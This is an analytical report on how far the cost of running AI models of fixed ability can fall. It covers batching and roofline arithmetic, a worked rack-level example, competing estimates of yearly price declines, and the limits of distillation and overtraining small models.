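# How much further the cost of running an AI model of fixed ability can fall

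## What determines the cost of running a model?

Inference means running a trained AI model to produce output, such as an answer to a question, a piece of code or the next step of a software agent. Training happens earlier, before the model goes into use, and sets its behaviour. Every use of a model costs money, but the cost of a given level of ability has fallen roughly tenfold a year. Smaller models, less precise number formats and better serving software have all contributed, and the savings from each may end at a different point.

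How far the cost of running a model falls affects how many automated researchers (AI systems that do the work of a human AI researcher) can run at once. That number equals the available computing power divided by the computing power each one needs. If each one needs half as much, twice as many can run on the same chips.

### Tokens, chip time and the price of chip time

The cost of any task is the product of three factors:

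cost of a task = tokens used × chip time per token × price of chip time

A token is the unit of text a model takes in or puts out, roughly three quarters of an English word. Chip time is how long the task occupies a GPU (graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that runs most large models). If an agent processes 100,000 tokens, each token takes 0.0002 chip-seconds, and a chip costs $3 an hour, the task occupies one chip for 20 seconds and costs about 1.7 cents. Cost here means what the provider spends on chips and power. The price a customer pays also includes the provider's margin, so price and cost can change by different amounts.

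Shorter chains of reasoning reduce the number of tokens, and so does a better agent harness, the software that gives a model tools and calls it repeatedly. Most other methods reduce the chip time per token. Distillation trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, which leaves fewer numbers to process. Quantization stores each number in fewer bits. A mixture-of-experts network uses only a small part of its parameters for each token. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens that the main model checks in one pass. Compressing the stored context and using more efficient serving software also save chip time.

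None of these changes the price of chip time, and the money they save is proportional to that price. Most of the price is the cost of the hardware. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) spreads the $350,000 cost of an eight-GPU server over two years of continuous use and adds electricity at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. The total is $21 an hour, of which electricity is only $1.

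Hardware prices can also rise. According to *The Great GPU Shortage*, a market report by the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, the rent for an Nvidia H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. A provider that halved its chip time per token over those months, and paid the going rent at both ends, would have cut its chip cost per token by 31 percent instead of 50. Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, found a steeper rise for the newest generation of chips, whose median posted price went from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. That rise is harder to interpret because the mix of chips on offer changed and a better chip does more work in an hour. The H100 figures track a single chip, so they are better evidence that rents rose.

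### What a chip does to produce a token

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. To process a token, the chip turns it into a list of numbers and multiplies that list by the weights, layer after layer. Each weight used requires one multiplication and one addition, so processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter. Active parameters are those used for that token, which in a sparse network are only some of the total.

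Attention, the mechanism through which each token draws on the tokens before it, requires further arithmetic. For every token, the model computes a "key" and a "value" in each layer. To process a later token, it compares that token's "query" with all the earlier keys and takes a weighted mix of the values. Earlier keys and values do not change as the text gets longer, so the server stores them in the KV cache, which grows with every token of input and output.

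Inference has two stages. In prefill, the chip processes the whole input in parallel and fills the KV cache. In decode, it produces the output one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before. Ma and Patterson (2026) explain in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that prefill resembles training and is often limited by the speed of arithmetic, while decode is limited by memory.

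The reason is how often the chip can reuse a weight once it has fetched it. Weights are stored in memory chips next to the processor, which must fetch them before it can multiply. During prefill of an 8,000-token input, the processor uses each fetched weight for all 8,000 tokens, but during decode for a single user, it has to fetch the whole set of weights again for every token. Engineers describe this with the roofline model. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the model's usual form, in which the achievable speed is the lesser of the chip's peak arithmetic rate and the product of its memory bandwidth and the number of operations done per byte fetched. Work limited by the arithmetic rate is compute-bound, and work limited by bandwidth is memory-bound.

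Memory bandwidth limits decoding for one user far more than arithmetic does. Yuan and Long calculate that an H100 can do about 591 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. Single-user decoding with 4-bit weights needs only about four operations per byte, so more than 99 percent of the chip's arithmetic capacity would be idle.

The remedy is batching: the server handles many requests together, so that one trip of the weights serves all of them. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, sets out the simplest case, a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) on a single chip with short inputs. Let N be the number of parameters, p the bytes per parameter, B the batch size, W the memory bandwidth and C the arithmetic rate. Then

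chip time per token = the larger of p·N / (B·W) and 2·N / C

The memory term shrinks as the batch grows, but the arithmetic term stays the same because every request needs its own multiplications. The two are equal at a batch size of p·C / 2W, which is about 300 for an H100 with 8-bit weights. Beyond that point, a bigger batch makes each user wait longer without lowering the cost per token.

Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX, told Dwarkesh Patel in *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served* that serving a model without batching can cost a thousand times more per token. Yuan and Long estimate that DeepSeek-R1 costs about $21 per million output tokens on one eight-GPU server with sixteen users, and $0.26 on a 96-GPU cluster with thousands. They argue for a rival chip aimed at small operators, so they have a reason to emphasize how poorly GPUs perform at small scale. The $21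 figure also assumes a comfortable reading speed for each user. With a hundred users on the same server, the cost falls to $9.41, but each user gets only six tokens a second. Even then, the cluster is about 36 times cheaper per token with the same model and the same kind of chip.

Requests in a batch share each read of the model's weights, but each request has its own KV cache, which the chip has to read in full for every new token. Batching can't spread these cache reads or the arithmetic across requests, so they set the minimum cost of a token.

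### A worked example: Kimi K2.6 on one rack

*Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives a full calculation for a current model. It uses Kimi K2.6, an open model from Moonshot with one trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token. The model runs on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked GPUs. Each second, the rack can perform 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations and move 576 terabytes of data. Each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 tokens of output, and B requests run together.

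At 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight, the trillion weights fill 500 gigabytes, which the rack reads from memory in 0.87 milliseconds. Decode repeats that read for each of the 1,000 output tokens, which takes 868 milliseconds regardless of how many requests are in the batch. Prefill reads the weights once, adding about one millisecond. Each request's KV cache averages about 265 mebibytes during decode, and reading it 1,000 times adds roughly half a millisecond per request. Total memory time for a batch of B requests is therefore 869 + 0.5B milliseconds.

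The model performs two operations for each of its 32 billion active parameters, or 64 billion per token, so the rack processes one request's 8,000 input tokens in about 0.7 milliseconds. Attention brings this to about one millisecond. In Epoch AI's combined formula, decode adds another half a millisecond per request, for a total of about 1.5 milliseconds.

These two totals can overlap. While decode waits for memory, the idle arithmetic units can work through the next batch's input, a practice with the name of chunked prefill. The time for a full cycle is then whichever total is larger:

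cycle time = the larger of 1.5B and 869 + 0.5B milliseconds

Throughput, the number of output tokens per second from the whole rack, is 1,000 × B divided by the cycle time.

| Batch size B | Arithmetic (ms) | Memory (ms) | Cycle (ms) | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 300 | 969 | 969 | 206,000 |
| 400 | 600 | 1,069 | 1,069 | 374,000 |
| 869 | 1,304 | 1,304 | 1,304 | 667,000 |
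| 2,000 | 3,000 | 1,869 | 3,000 | 667,000 |

Up to 869 requests, an extra request adds a full 1,000 tokens of output and only half a millisecond of time, because the weights are travelling anyway. Past 869 the arithmetic takes longer than the memory traffic. Output and cycle time then grow in the same proportion, B cancels out, and throughput stays at 1,000 tokens per 1.5 milliseconds. (The crossing point depends heavily on the length of the input; at 25,000 tokens it drops to 130.)

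In this example, decode alone would stay memory-bound at every batch size, because reading the data specific to each request from memory takes 0.5 milliseconds, at least as long as the request's decode arithmetic. The rack becomes compute-bound only because prefill adds so much arithmetic.

Epoch AI calculates that the arithmetic of decode takes 0.3 milliseconds per request but inconsistently uses 0.5 in the cycle formula. With 0.3, the crossing would be near 1,090 requests and the ceiling near 770,000 tokens per second, but the overall pattern would be the same. A rule of thumb that Pope gave Dwarkesh Patel puts the crossing at a similar number of requests. Under this rule, a server should process about 300 tokens per step, multiplied by the ratio of total to active parameters, to balance memory and arithmetic. For Kimi K2.6, that is about 9,400 tokens. Each request supplies an average of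 nine tokens per step, eight of input and one of output, so reaching that total would take a little over 1,000 requests.

### Savings in memory traffic and savings in arithmetic

How much an efficiency gain helps depends on whether the server's batch size is below or above the crossing. Halving the bytes per weight without changing the arithmetic shortens the cycle at a batch of 200 from 969 to about 535 milliseconds, or by 45 percent, but has no effect at a batch of 2,000. Halving the arithmetic has no effect at 200. At 2,000 it shortens the cycle from 3,000 to 1,869 milliseconds, rather than to 1,500, because memory traffic becomes the limit.

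At the crossing, halving either the weight traffic or the arithmetic helps only if the operator also changes the batch size. With half the weight traffic, the rack reaches its old ceiling of 667,000 tokens per second with 435 simultaneous requests instead of 869, and each user gets the answer in half the time. This helps users and small providers but doesn't lower the minimum cost per token. With half the arithmetic, the ceiling doubles to 1.33 million tokens per second, but the provider needs about 3,500 simultaneous requests to reach it. Further cuts in arithmetic are soon limited by cache reads, which take half a microsecond per request regardless of batch size.

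So halving the memory or cutting the operations to a third does not necessarily reduce the cost by the same proportion. Techniques that shrink the whole model lower both the memory term and the arithmetic term. Quantization often does too, because a chip with circuits for the smaller format also does arithmetic faster in that format. The example's figure of 720 quadrillion operations per second is already for 4-bit numbers.

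Speed also complicates the comparison. In the table, going from 869 requests to 200 makes each user's text arrive about a third faster but more than triples the chip time per token. Dwarkesh Patel mentions coding services that charge six times the price for two and a half times the speed. A fair comparison of costs between two years has to hold both speed and ability constant, which is rarely possible with price lists.

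Hardware changes could also shift the balance between memory and arithmetic, but the evidence conflicts on which way. Ma and Patterson expect memory to fall further behind. They report that the 64-bit arithmetic rate of Nvidia's GPUs grew 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth grew 17-fold. They also report that the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips became about 35 percent more expensive per unit of bandwidth from 2023 to 2025. Pope, however, finds that the ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth has stayed reasonably stable over the last three Nvidia generations. Epoch AI estimates that the world's installed memory bandwidth for inference is growing 4.1-fold a year, against 3.4-fold for arithmetic. The 2012–2022 figures are the least relevant of these, because inference does not use 64-bit arithmetic. The recent figures give no strong reason to expect either resource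 to become so plentiful that saving it stops mattering.

### Headroom and three kinds of limit

Headroom is the current cost of running a fixed capability divided by the lowest possible cost. A fixed capability is a level of ability, usually a benchmark score, that is held constant while costs are compared over time. If headroom is one, the cost can't fall any further, while a headroom of ten means it could still fall to a tenth of its current level.

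The ceiling of 667,000 tokens per second applies only to Kimi K2.6 in this number format on this rack. If a model half the size could do the same work, the ceiling would be higher, and the roofline calculation doesn't rule out such a model. The lowest possible cost of Kimi K2.6's abilities therefore depends on how far the size of the model, the bits per weight, the number of tokens and other such factors can be reduced. Some of these limits are known with much more certainty than others.

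A proved bound follows from mathematics, so it holds whenever its assumptions do. For example, a trillion 4-bit weights contain 4 trillion bits, so they cannot store more than 4 trillion bits of independent facts. Such bounds are rare and often far from current practice. They also no longer apply if a model is built in a way that breaks their assumptions, such as by looking facts up in an external database instead of storing them.

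A wall seen in experiments is a point past which every method tried so far fails. For example, if every known way of storing a model's weights in fewer bits ruins its accuracy below a certain number of bits per weight, that number is a wall. It may reflect a basic property of neural networks, or only the limits of current methods, which later work could overcome. The wall is more likely to be fundamental when different methods fail at the same point and when theory explains why.

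An engineering shortfall is the gap between what existing hardware could deliver for a given model and what it does deliver. Improvement is clearly possible, but it is uncertain how much effort it would take. Erdil built his model partly so that an engineer who measures 15 percent utilisation can tell whether that is poor or close to the best available. Epoch AI fitted its own calculation to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same core architecture as K2.6. In the best fit, the chips reached 65 percent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their rated bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. In a fuller version of the calculation, which includes speculative decoding, these corrections reduce the rack's output from about 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000.

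The low bandwidth figure raises the crossing point. Dividing each term of the cycle formula by its measured efficiency, and ignoring the fixed delay, moves it from 869 requests to about 4,500. Real servers are therefore memory-bound over a much wider range than ideal ones, which makes savings in memory traffic worth more. However, the 30 percent figure partly reflects communication between chips, which smaller weights would not speed up.

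If each of the 72 chips costs, say, $5 an hour, then at 400,000 tokens per second a million output tokens would cost the provider about 25 cents, including the processing of eight million input tokens. Moonshot charges $4.00 per million output tokens. Epoch AI guesses that the company sells close to cost. If so, its servers must run well below even the corrected estimate, because of idle hours, older chips, longer inputs or smaller batches. But the guess may be wrong. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the sixteenfold gap is profit and how much is waste, so a list price gives only a rough upper limit on what the model costs to run.

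## How fast has the cost of a fixed ability fallen, and is the fall slowing?

A model's listed price is a rough upper limit on what it costs to run. Matching several years of prices with test scores shows how fast that limit has fallen for a fixed ability. Recent estimates of the fall vary from 1.7-fold to 13-fold a year, mainly because researchers track different prices and hold different things fixed.

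### Epoch AI's 13-fold estimate

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, tracks the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. For each score and date, Roodman and a colleague, Emberson, looked for the cheapest way to reach that score across models, token budgets and settings for how long a model reasons. They measured dollars per question, so the result reflects both the number of tokens and the price of each one.

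Since 2023 the cost of a fixed ability has fallen by an average of 47 percent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026) report in their summary, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the fall was 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. They think the rate was similar as far back as late 2021, but the evidence from before 2023 is coarser, and TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) describes the figures for that period as partly extrapolated.

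Their best-known example is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75 percent for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored the same for $0.0004 a question. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) used this example to illustrate the 13-fold trend, but the cost fell 725-fold over that time, or roughly 80-fold a year. A fall this fast is typical only of scores that models have recently reached for the first time.

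### What is left after hardware and competition

At MIT, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower fall and divided it into causes. They took archived token prices from the cheapest provider of each model and multiplied them by the number of tokens the model had used on a benchmark. With data from April 2024 to November 2025, they fitted the equation

log(cost of the benchmark) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time

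The logit of a score s is ln(s / (1 − s)), which stretches differences near 0 and 100 percent. The coefficient c gives the change in cost over time for a fixed score. The main results exclude any model that had a lower score and a higher price than an earlier model.

Costs fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, 11.7-fold on AIME (competition mathematics problems) and 4.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix real software bugs. These estimates are very uncertain. The 90 percent interval for GPQA Diamond runs from 2.4 to 11.5, so Epoch AI's average of 13 lies just outside it. The interval for SWE-bench Verified runs from 0.7 to 32, so the cost of such work may not have fallen at all.

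To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models. Anyone can download these and sell access to them, so providers have little room for a mark-up. The researchers then divided the yearly fall in price by the yearly improvement in hardware, which they estimated at about 1.43-fold because chips of a given performance had become 30 percent cheaper each year.

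| Fall in cost per year | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All models on the price frontier | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6-fold | 4.7-fold |
| Open-weight models, after removing hardware gains | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |

The remaining threefold fall covers everything else that makes a model cheaper to run, including distillation, better training data and sparse networks. Of these estimates, it comes closest to measuring technical progress in inference, and forecasters already rely on it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives it half the weight in an estimate of how fast AI becomes more efficient, and divides the other half among three other measures.

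This result depends on following the cheapest models, however. Across all open-weight models, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than the gain from hardware alone. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers were aiming for speed or for abilities the test does not cover. Someone who wants to run as many copies of a capable model as possible should still look at the trend for the cheapest models. The hardware correction is also specific to those years. Chip rental prices rose from late 2025, so applying the same correction to 2026 prices would understate technical progress.

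### Why Zhu's price index falls more slowly

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, calculated that the cost of a fixed ability fell by only about 40 percent a year, or 1.7-fold, between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95 percent interval of 10 to 59 percent. An earlier version gave 52 percent, but Zhu lowered the figure after finding that a change of data source had caused the drop in the last month.

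Zhu built a hedonic index, a tool that economists use for products such as computers, whose quality changes quickly. It starts from a single capability score for each model, estimated from results on 64 benchmarks, and fits

log(price per token) = a + b × capability + month effect

The month effects measure how prices change when capability stays the same. Over the 18 months, the average list price rose by 0.07 a year in logarithms, while the average capability of the models on sale rose by about one and a half standard deviations. Given how much more the more capable models cost, that improvement was equivalent to a price fall of 0.58 a year. Subtracting the 0.07 rise leaves a fall of 0.51 a year in logarithms, or 40 percent a year.

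Roodman and Emberson count only the cheapest way to reach a score, so they drop an expensive model once a cheaper one matches it. Zhu's index includes the expensive model for as long as it is on sale. This difference explains only part of the gap, because Zhu also tracked the lowest price among models above the median capability of January 2025, and that price fell only 1.6-fold a year. Among models above the 75th percentile, the lowest price fell 2.3-fold a year.

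Much of the remaining difference probably arises because Zhu's index tracks the price per token rather than the cost per question. If a new model answers a question with a tenth of the tokens at the same price per token, the question costs a tenth as much, but Zhu's index does not change. Also, several models had already passed Zhu's two thresholds by January 2025, whereas Roodman and Emberson's data include scores that models had only just reached, and costs fall fastest for those scores.

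Zhu's index also weights rarely used and popular models equally. For 56 models with usage data from one marketplace in 2025, an unweighted version of the index fell about 7-fold a year, while a version weighted by tokens used fell about 22-fold. The sample is small, but it suggests that buyers moved to the cheaper models much faster than the full list of prices implies.

Zhu's main figure is useful for a statistical office tracking the whole market. For estimating how much further the cost of a fixed ability can fall, cost per completed task is a better measure, because the question concerns the cheapest way to get that ability. Zhu also tried to calculate cost per task, but had only one measurement of each model's token use and only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier. The result was too uncertain to confirm or contradict the 13-fold estimate.

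### Costs fall more slowly as an ability gets older

The 13-fold average combines fast early falls with much slower later ones. Roodman and Bye report that the cost of reaching a given score falls by 66 percent a quarter at first, or 75-fold a year. Two years later it falls by 32 percent a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. They call this half as fast, but because the falls compound, logarithms give a better comparison, and on a log scale the later rate is a little over a third of the earlier one.

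This slowdown depends on the age of each performance level rather than the calendar date. New levels keep entering the data, and their costs fall steeply at first, so the average fall can stay at 13-fold even while the cost of every older level falls ever more slowly.

How much further the cost of an old ability level can fall depends on how the decline slows, which the two published rates are not enough to determine. The three patterns below all fit those rates, but they are illustrations rather than forecasts. If the logarithmic rate of decline keeps dropping by the same amount each quarter, it reaches zero after about another year, and the cost falls only another 2.4-fold. If the rate keeps shrinking by the same proportion each quarter, the cost eventually falls another 20-fold. If the rate declines in inverse proportion to the level's age, the cost keeps falling without limit.

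Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competition and better technology bring the price down. For this premium to explain the whole slowdown, companies would have to start out charging 6 to 16 times as much, relative to cost, as they do two years later. At the two rates, the price would fall roughly 140- to 350-fold in total over the two years, depending on the shape of the curve, compared with 22-fold at a steady 4.7-fold a year.

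Growing competition is unlikely to explain why prices fell faster at high scores than at low ones, because Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern among open-weight models, whose providers compete from the start. Competition did affect some prices. Among models scoring 40 to 60 percent on GPQA Diamond, prices dropped suddenly for closed models but not for open ones. In Zhu's data, the list price of an individual model falls only about 7 percent a year after launch. Most of the decline comes from new models, which may be cheaper because they are more efficient, because their makers accept a lower margin, or both.

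The alternative explanation is that efficiency gains run out. Across all models, Gundlach and colleagues found that costs fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. Hardware accounts for a factor of 1.43 in the lowest band, leaving about 20 percent a year from everything else. One would expect this if the smallest models had little room left for savings. But developers also have less reason to work on abilities that already cost almost nothing, so a slow fall in price doesn't prove that the cost is near its minimum.

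Part of the early fall in cost may occur because the first model to reach a new score is often near the limit of its ability and has to reason at length. On one mathematics benchmark, using 100 times more computing at inference raised a model's score from about 20 to 80 percent. At that rate, each ten-point gain slightly more than doubles the cost. A later model that scores 20 points higher for the same money could then match the old record for about a fifth of the cost. Most of this saving would come in the first months after a score is first reached, so the cost of reaching that score would fall more slowly afterwards, even if margins never changed and efficiency kept improving at a steady rate.

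There is less evidence that the overall trend is slowing. Zhu's index did not fall between January and July 2026, but CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* reported that the cost per task at one level of ability fell from $1.22 in February 2026 to $0.022 in August. The post concluded that the decline was accelerating, but it tracked a level of ability that had recently been at the frontier, where costs normally fall steeply. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, TechSpot reported that costs changed little for a long period and then dropped sharply in mid-2026. Costs move in jumps when a cheap model comes out, and two months account for half of the total fall in Zhu's index, so a few months of data can suggest either slowing or acceleration.

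### Why the best model can still become more expensive

While the cost of getting any fixed score has fallen, the cost of getting the highest score has risen. Gundlach and colleagues found that running the record-holding model on a benchmark became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. Suppose the best model of one year completes a test for $10. A year later, another model gets the same score for $1, but the new record-holder needs 50 times as much computing as that model used, so its run costs $50, five times as much as the old record.

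In October 2025, Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that this burden would persist. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. In OpenAI's charts for its first reasoning model, o1, 100 times more reinforcement learning raised the score on AIME from about 33 to 66 percent, while 100 times more computing at inference raised it from about 20 to 80 percent. Matching that larger gain through training alone would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Ord concluded that this training helps mostly by teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning. A company pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but it pays for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model.

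AI agents can complete longer and longer tasks, but Ord also notes in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that charts of this trend usually leave out what the work costs. A longer task can cost more without being worse value, since a person would also charge more for a week's work than for an hour's.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepted that new and harder tasks often need longer outputs but disputed that the extra cost would last. It estimated that the cost of a given ability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year because models get smaller, tokens get cheaper and reasoning gets shorter. At the 10-fold rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later. Ord's figures for agents covered only models that were the best available at their release, so they could not show this later decline. Epoch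 AI also thought the evidence on reinforcement learning was thin. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, and in another study a better training algorithm more than doubled the improvement from additional computing.

Epoch AI is right about any particular ability, but each new ability brings back the high initial cost that Ord describes, so a company that always switches to the best model keeps paying it. If a certain level of ability is enough for automated research, a lab can run more copies of a model each year as that level becomes cheaper. But if better models make much faster progress, the lab may prefer to run a few copies of the newest one.

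### How far to trust prices and benchmark scores

All these estimates use prices, but the room for further decline depends on cost. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr pointed out that investors have allowed AI companies to sell at a loss. A constant subsidy would not affect the estimated rate of decline, but a growing one would exaggerate it. If companies went from selling at cost to selling at a third of cost over three years, a 13-fold annual fall in price would reflect a 9-fold annual fall in cost.

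The same change would matter far more for smaller estimates over shorter periods. It would reduce the threefold annual gain that Gundlach and colleagues found over 19 months to about 1.6-fold. Open-weight prices are less vulnerable to this error because many independent hosts would have to keep increasing their losses. List prices also leave out discounts for large customers, and Zhu could not tell whether these had grown or shrunk, so the direction of the resulting error is unknown.

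Epoch AI's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026) used chip sales and Epoch's own performance measurements, and found that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold while computing capacity, measured in 8-bit arithmetic, had grown 2.6-fold. The same amount of computing could therefore run about 1.8 times as much agent work. Some of that gain could come from faster memory rather than better software, but none of it can come from a change in profit margins, because the estimate doesn't use price lists.

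Benchmark scores may be a more serious problem than prices. If a small model has seen the test questions in training, it can match a larger model's score without matching its ability. Zhu tested nine of the benchmarks that anchor the capability scale and found that six behaved differently for models released in different years. Such contamination could explain the pattern, but so could other differences between older and newer models. Leaving out all six benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it reduced the estimated annual fall from 59 to 32 percent in the version of the index that takes the capability estimates at face value. In the main version, the estimate went from 40 to 29 percent, with an interval wide enough to include no fall. The estimated rate therefore depends heavily on the choice of tests.

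Even a clean test may overstate the ability of cheap models. Epoch AI noted in its reply to Ord that distilled models tend to do especially well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere. It also warned that models below a certain size may never have strong general abilities as agents, however developers train them.

Benchmark scores can also miss large differences in open-ended work. For Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), staff gave six models tasks from their own jobs and graded the results by hand. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks, but Astra scored 17 points lower on these tasks. A cheap model that matches an expensive one on GPQA Diamond could be worse at research by a similar margin. So the cost of research work has probably fallen more slowly than the cost of answering exam questions.

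## How small can a model be and keep its abilities?

Part of the fall in cost comes from small models that match the scores of older, larger ones. A smaller model needs less memory traffic and less arithmetic, so it saves money at any batch size. Developers make a small model better than its size would suggest mainly by teaching it with a larger model or by training it for longer.

### How distillation works

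At each step, a language model produces a list of probabilities, one for every token in its vocabulary. In ordinary training, it reads real text and adjusts its weights to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. All other tokens count as equally wrong. In distillation, a large model (the teacher) reads the same text, and the small model (the student) adjusts its weights to match the teacher's whole list. Training reduces the quantity

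loss = − Σ p(a) · log q(a)

where p(a) is the teacher's probability for token a, q(a) is the student's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose the text reads "The cat sat on the mat". Before the last word, the teacher might give 50 percent to "mat", 20 percent to "floor" and almost nothing to "treaty". A single example then teaches the student that "floor" was also a reasonable choice. Ordinary training would need many examples to get this across.

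Matching probabilities requires access to the teacher's inner workings. A developer who can get only text from the teacher can ask it to solve problems, then train the student on the solutions and written reasoning like any other text. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the start-up Thinking Machines Lab used data from other companies' open models, including Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of training its first model, Inkling.

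Both methods have the same weakness. The student practises on text that someone else wrote, but in use it has to continue its own. After an early mistake, it can end up in a situation that never came up in training. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write its own attempts. The teacher reads each attempt and computes the probability that it would have given to every token, and the student's penalty for a token is

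penalty = log q(token) − log p(token)

If the student gives a wrong step a probability of 60 percent and the teacher gives it 1 percent, the penalty is ln 60, or about 4.1. If both give it 60 percent, the penalty is zero. The student therefore gets a correction at the step where it went wrong, whereas reinforcement learning often gives a single reward for the whole attempt. But the student has to generate text throughout training, which is slow.

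### Training a small model for longer

The alternative to a teacher is more data. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, give the usual relation between a model's size, its training data and its loss, which here measures how badly it predicts text:

L = E + (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers estimate the other constants from many training runs. The first fraction shrinks as the model grows and the second shrinks as the data grows, so extra data can make up for a smaller model.

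Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations. For a fixed number of operations, training on roughly 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss. Overtraining means using more tokens per parameter than that. Overtraining a small model costs more than training a larger one to the same loss, but the developer pays the extra cost once and then saves on every use because the smaller model is cheaper to run.

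For a worked example, let α and β both be 1/3, which is close to values that researchers have fitted to real models. The two fractions are then equal at the cheapest combination of size and data. Call each of them 1 unit, so that they add up to 2. Halving the size of the model raises the first fraction to 1.26 units, the cube root of 2. To keep the same loss, the second has to fall to 0.74, which takes about 2.5 times as many training tokens. (E and γ don't matter here, because the sum in the brackets stays the same.)

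The table applies this to a model with 80 billion parameters. The last column compares each model with the one in the row above, counting only arithmetic. It shows how many tokens the model has to process in use before the savings make up for its extra training.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Tokens in use to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 billion | 1.6 trillion | 1 | – |
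| 40 billion | 3.9 trillion | 1.2 | 2.2 trillion |
| 20 billion | 23 trillion | 3.6 | 45 trillion |
| 16 billion | 66 trillion | 8.2 | 445 trillion |
| 10 billion | no amount is enough | – | – |

The first halving requires only 23 percent more training compute. Going from 20 to 16 billion parameters cuts the running cost by just a fifth but more than doubles the training compute. At 10 billion, the first fraction alone reaches 2 units, so the model could not match the original even with unlimited data.

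The eightfold limit depends on the exponents, and would be about tenfold if both were 0.3 and sixfold if both were 0.4. It also applies to only one training recipe, since cleaner data or a better network design changes the constants. Storing the weights in fewer bits may cancel some of the saving, because overtrained models lose more accuracy when this is done.

### Why a better teacher can make a worse student

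Distillation could in principle get around the limit on overtraining. To find out when it helps, Busbridge and colleagues trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. The students learned by matching the teacher's probabilities. The results fit a formula that predicts a student's loss to within about 1 percent:

student's loss = teacher's loss + g · (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

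N is now the student's parameter count and D is the number of tokens it trains on, and the constants have new values. The factor g depends on the teacher's loss and on how it compares with the loss the student would reach without a teacher. As the teacher gets better, the first term falls but g rises, because the teacher's predictions become harder for the student to imitate. Past a certain point, g rises by more than enough to offset the fall in the first term, so a stronger teacher produces a worse student.

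Researchers call this the capacity gap. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) proposed that the student's size determines the best teacher size. Busbridge and colleagues later found that the teacher's size affects the student only through the teacher's loss. A small teacher trained a lot and a large one trained less produce equally good students if their losses are the same. So a lab with a very strong model may get a better small model by using a weaker teacher.

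The study also found that distillation does not reach a lower loss than ordinary training when both have enough data. If a good teacher already exists, distillation gets a student close to the limit for its size with less data. If a lab has to train a teacher for just one student, it would do better to use the computing power to train the student directly.

This is strong evidence about predicting web text, which the experiments measured, but weaker evidence about reasoning. The students did not train on worked solutions or get feedback on their own attempts, and a model can become much better at mathematics without getting better at predicting ordinary web pages.

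### The Densing Law

The limits above assume a fixed recipe, but recipes have improved quickly. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure how quickly with what they call capability density:

density = effective parameters / actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same benchmark score. Density is the effective count divided by the actual count, so a model with 4 billion parameters that performs as well as a reference model with 12 billion has a density of 3.

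To calculate this, the researchers trained small reference models with 5 million to 800 million parameters and fitted a curve that predicts loss on benchmark answers from model size and the amount of training data. Models this small mostly score close to chance on the benchmarks, so the researchers fitted a second curve to larger existing models to convert loss into a score. Using both curves in reverse converts any model's score into an effective size, which is the size a reference model would need to get the same score if it were trained on one trillion tokens.

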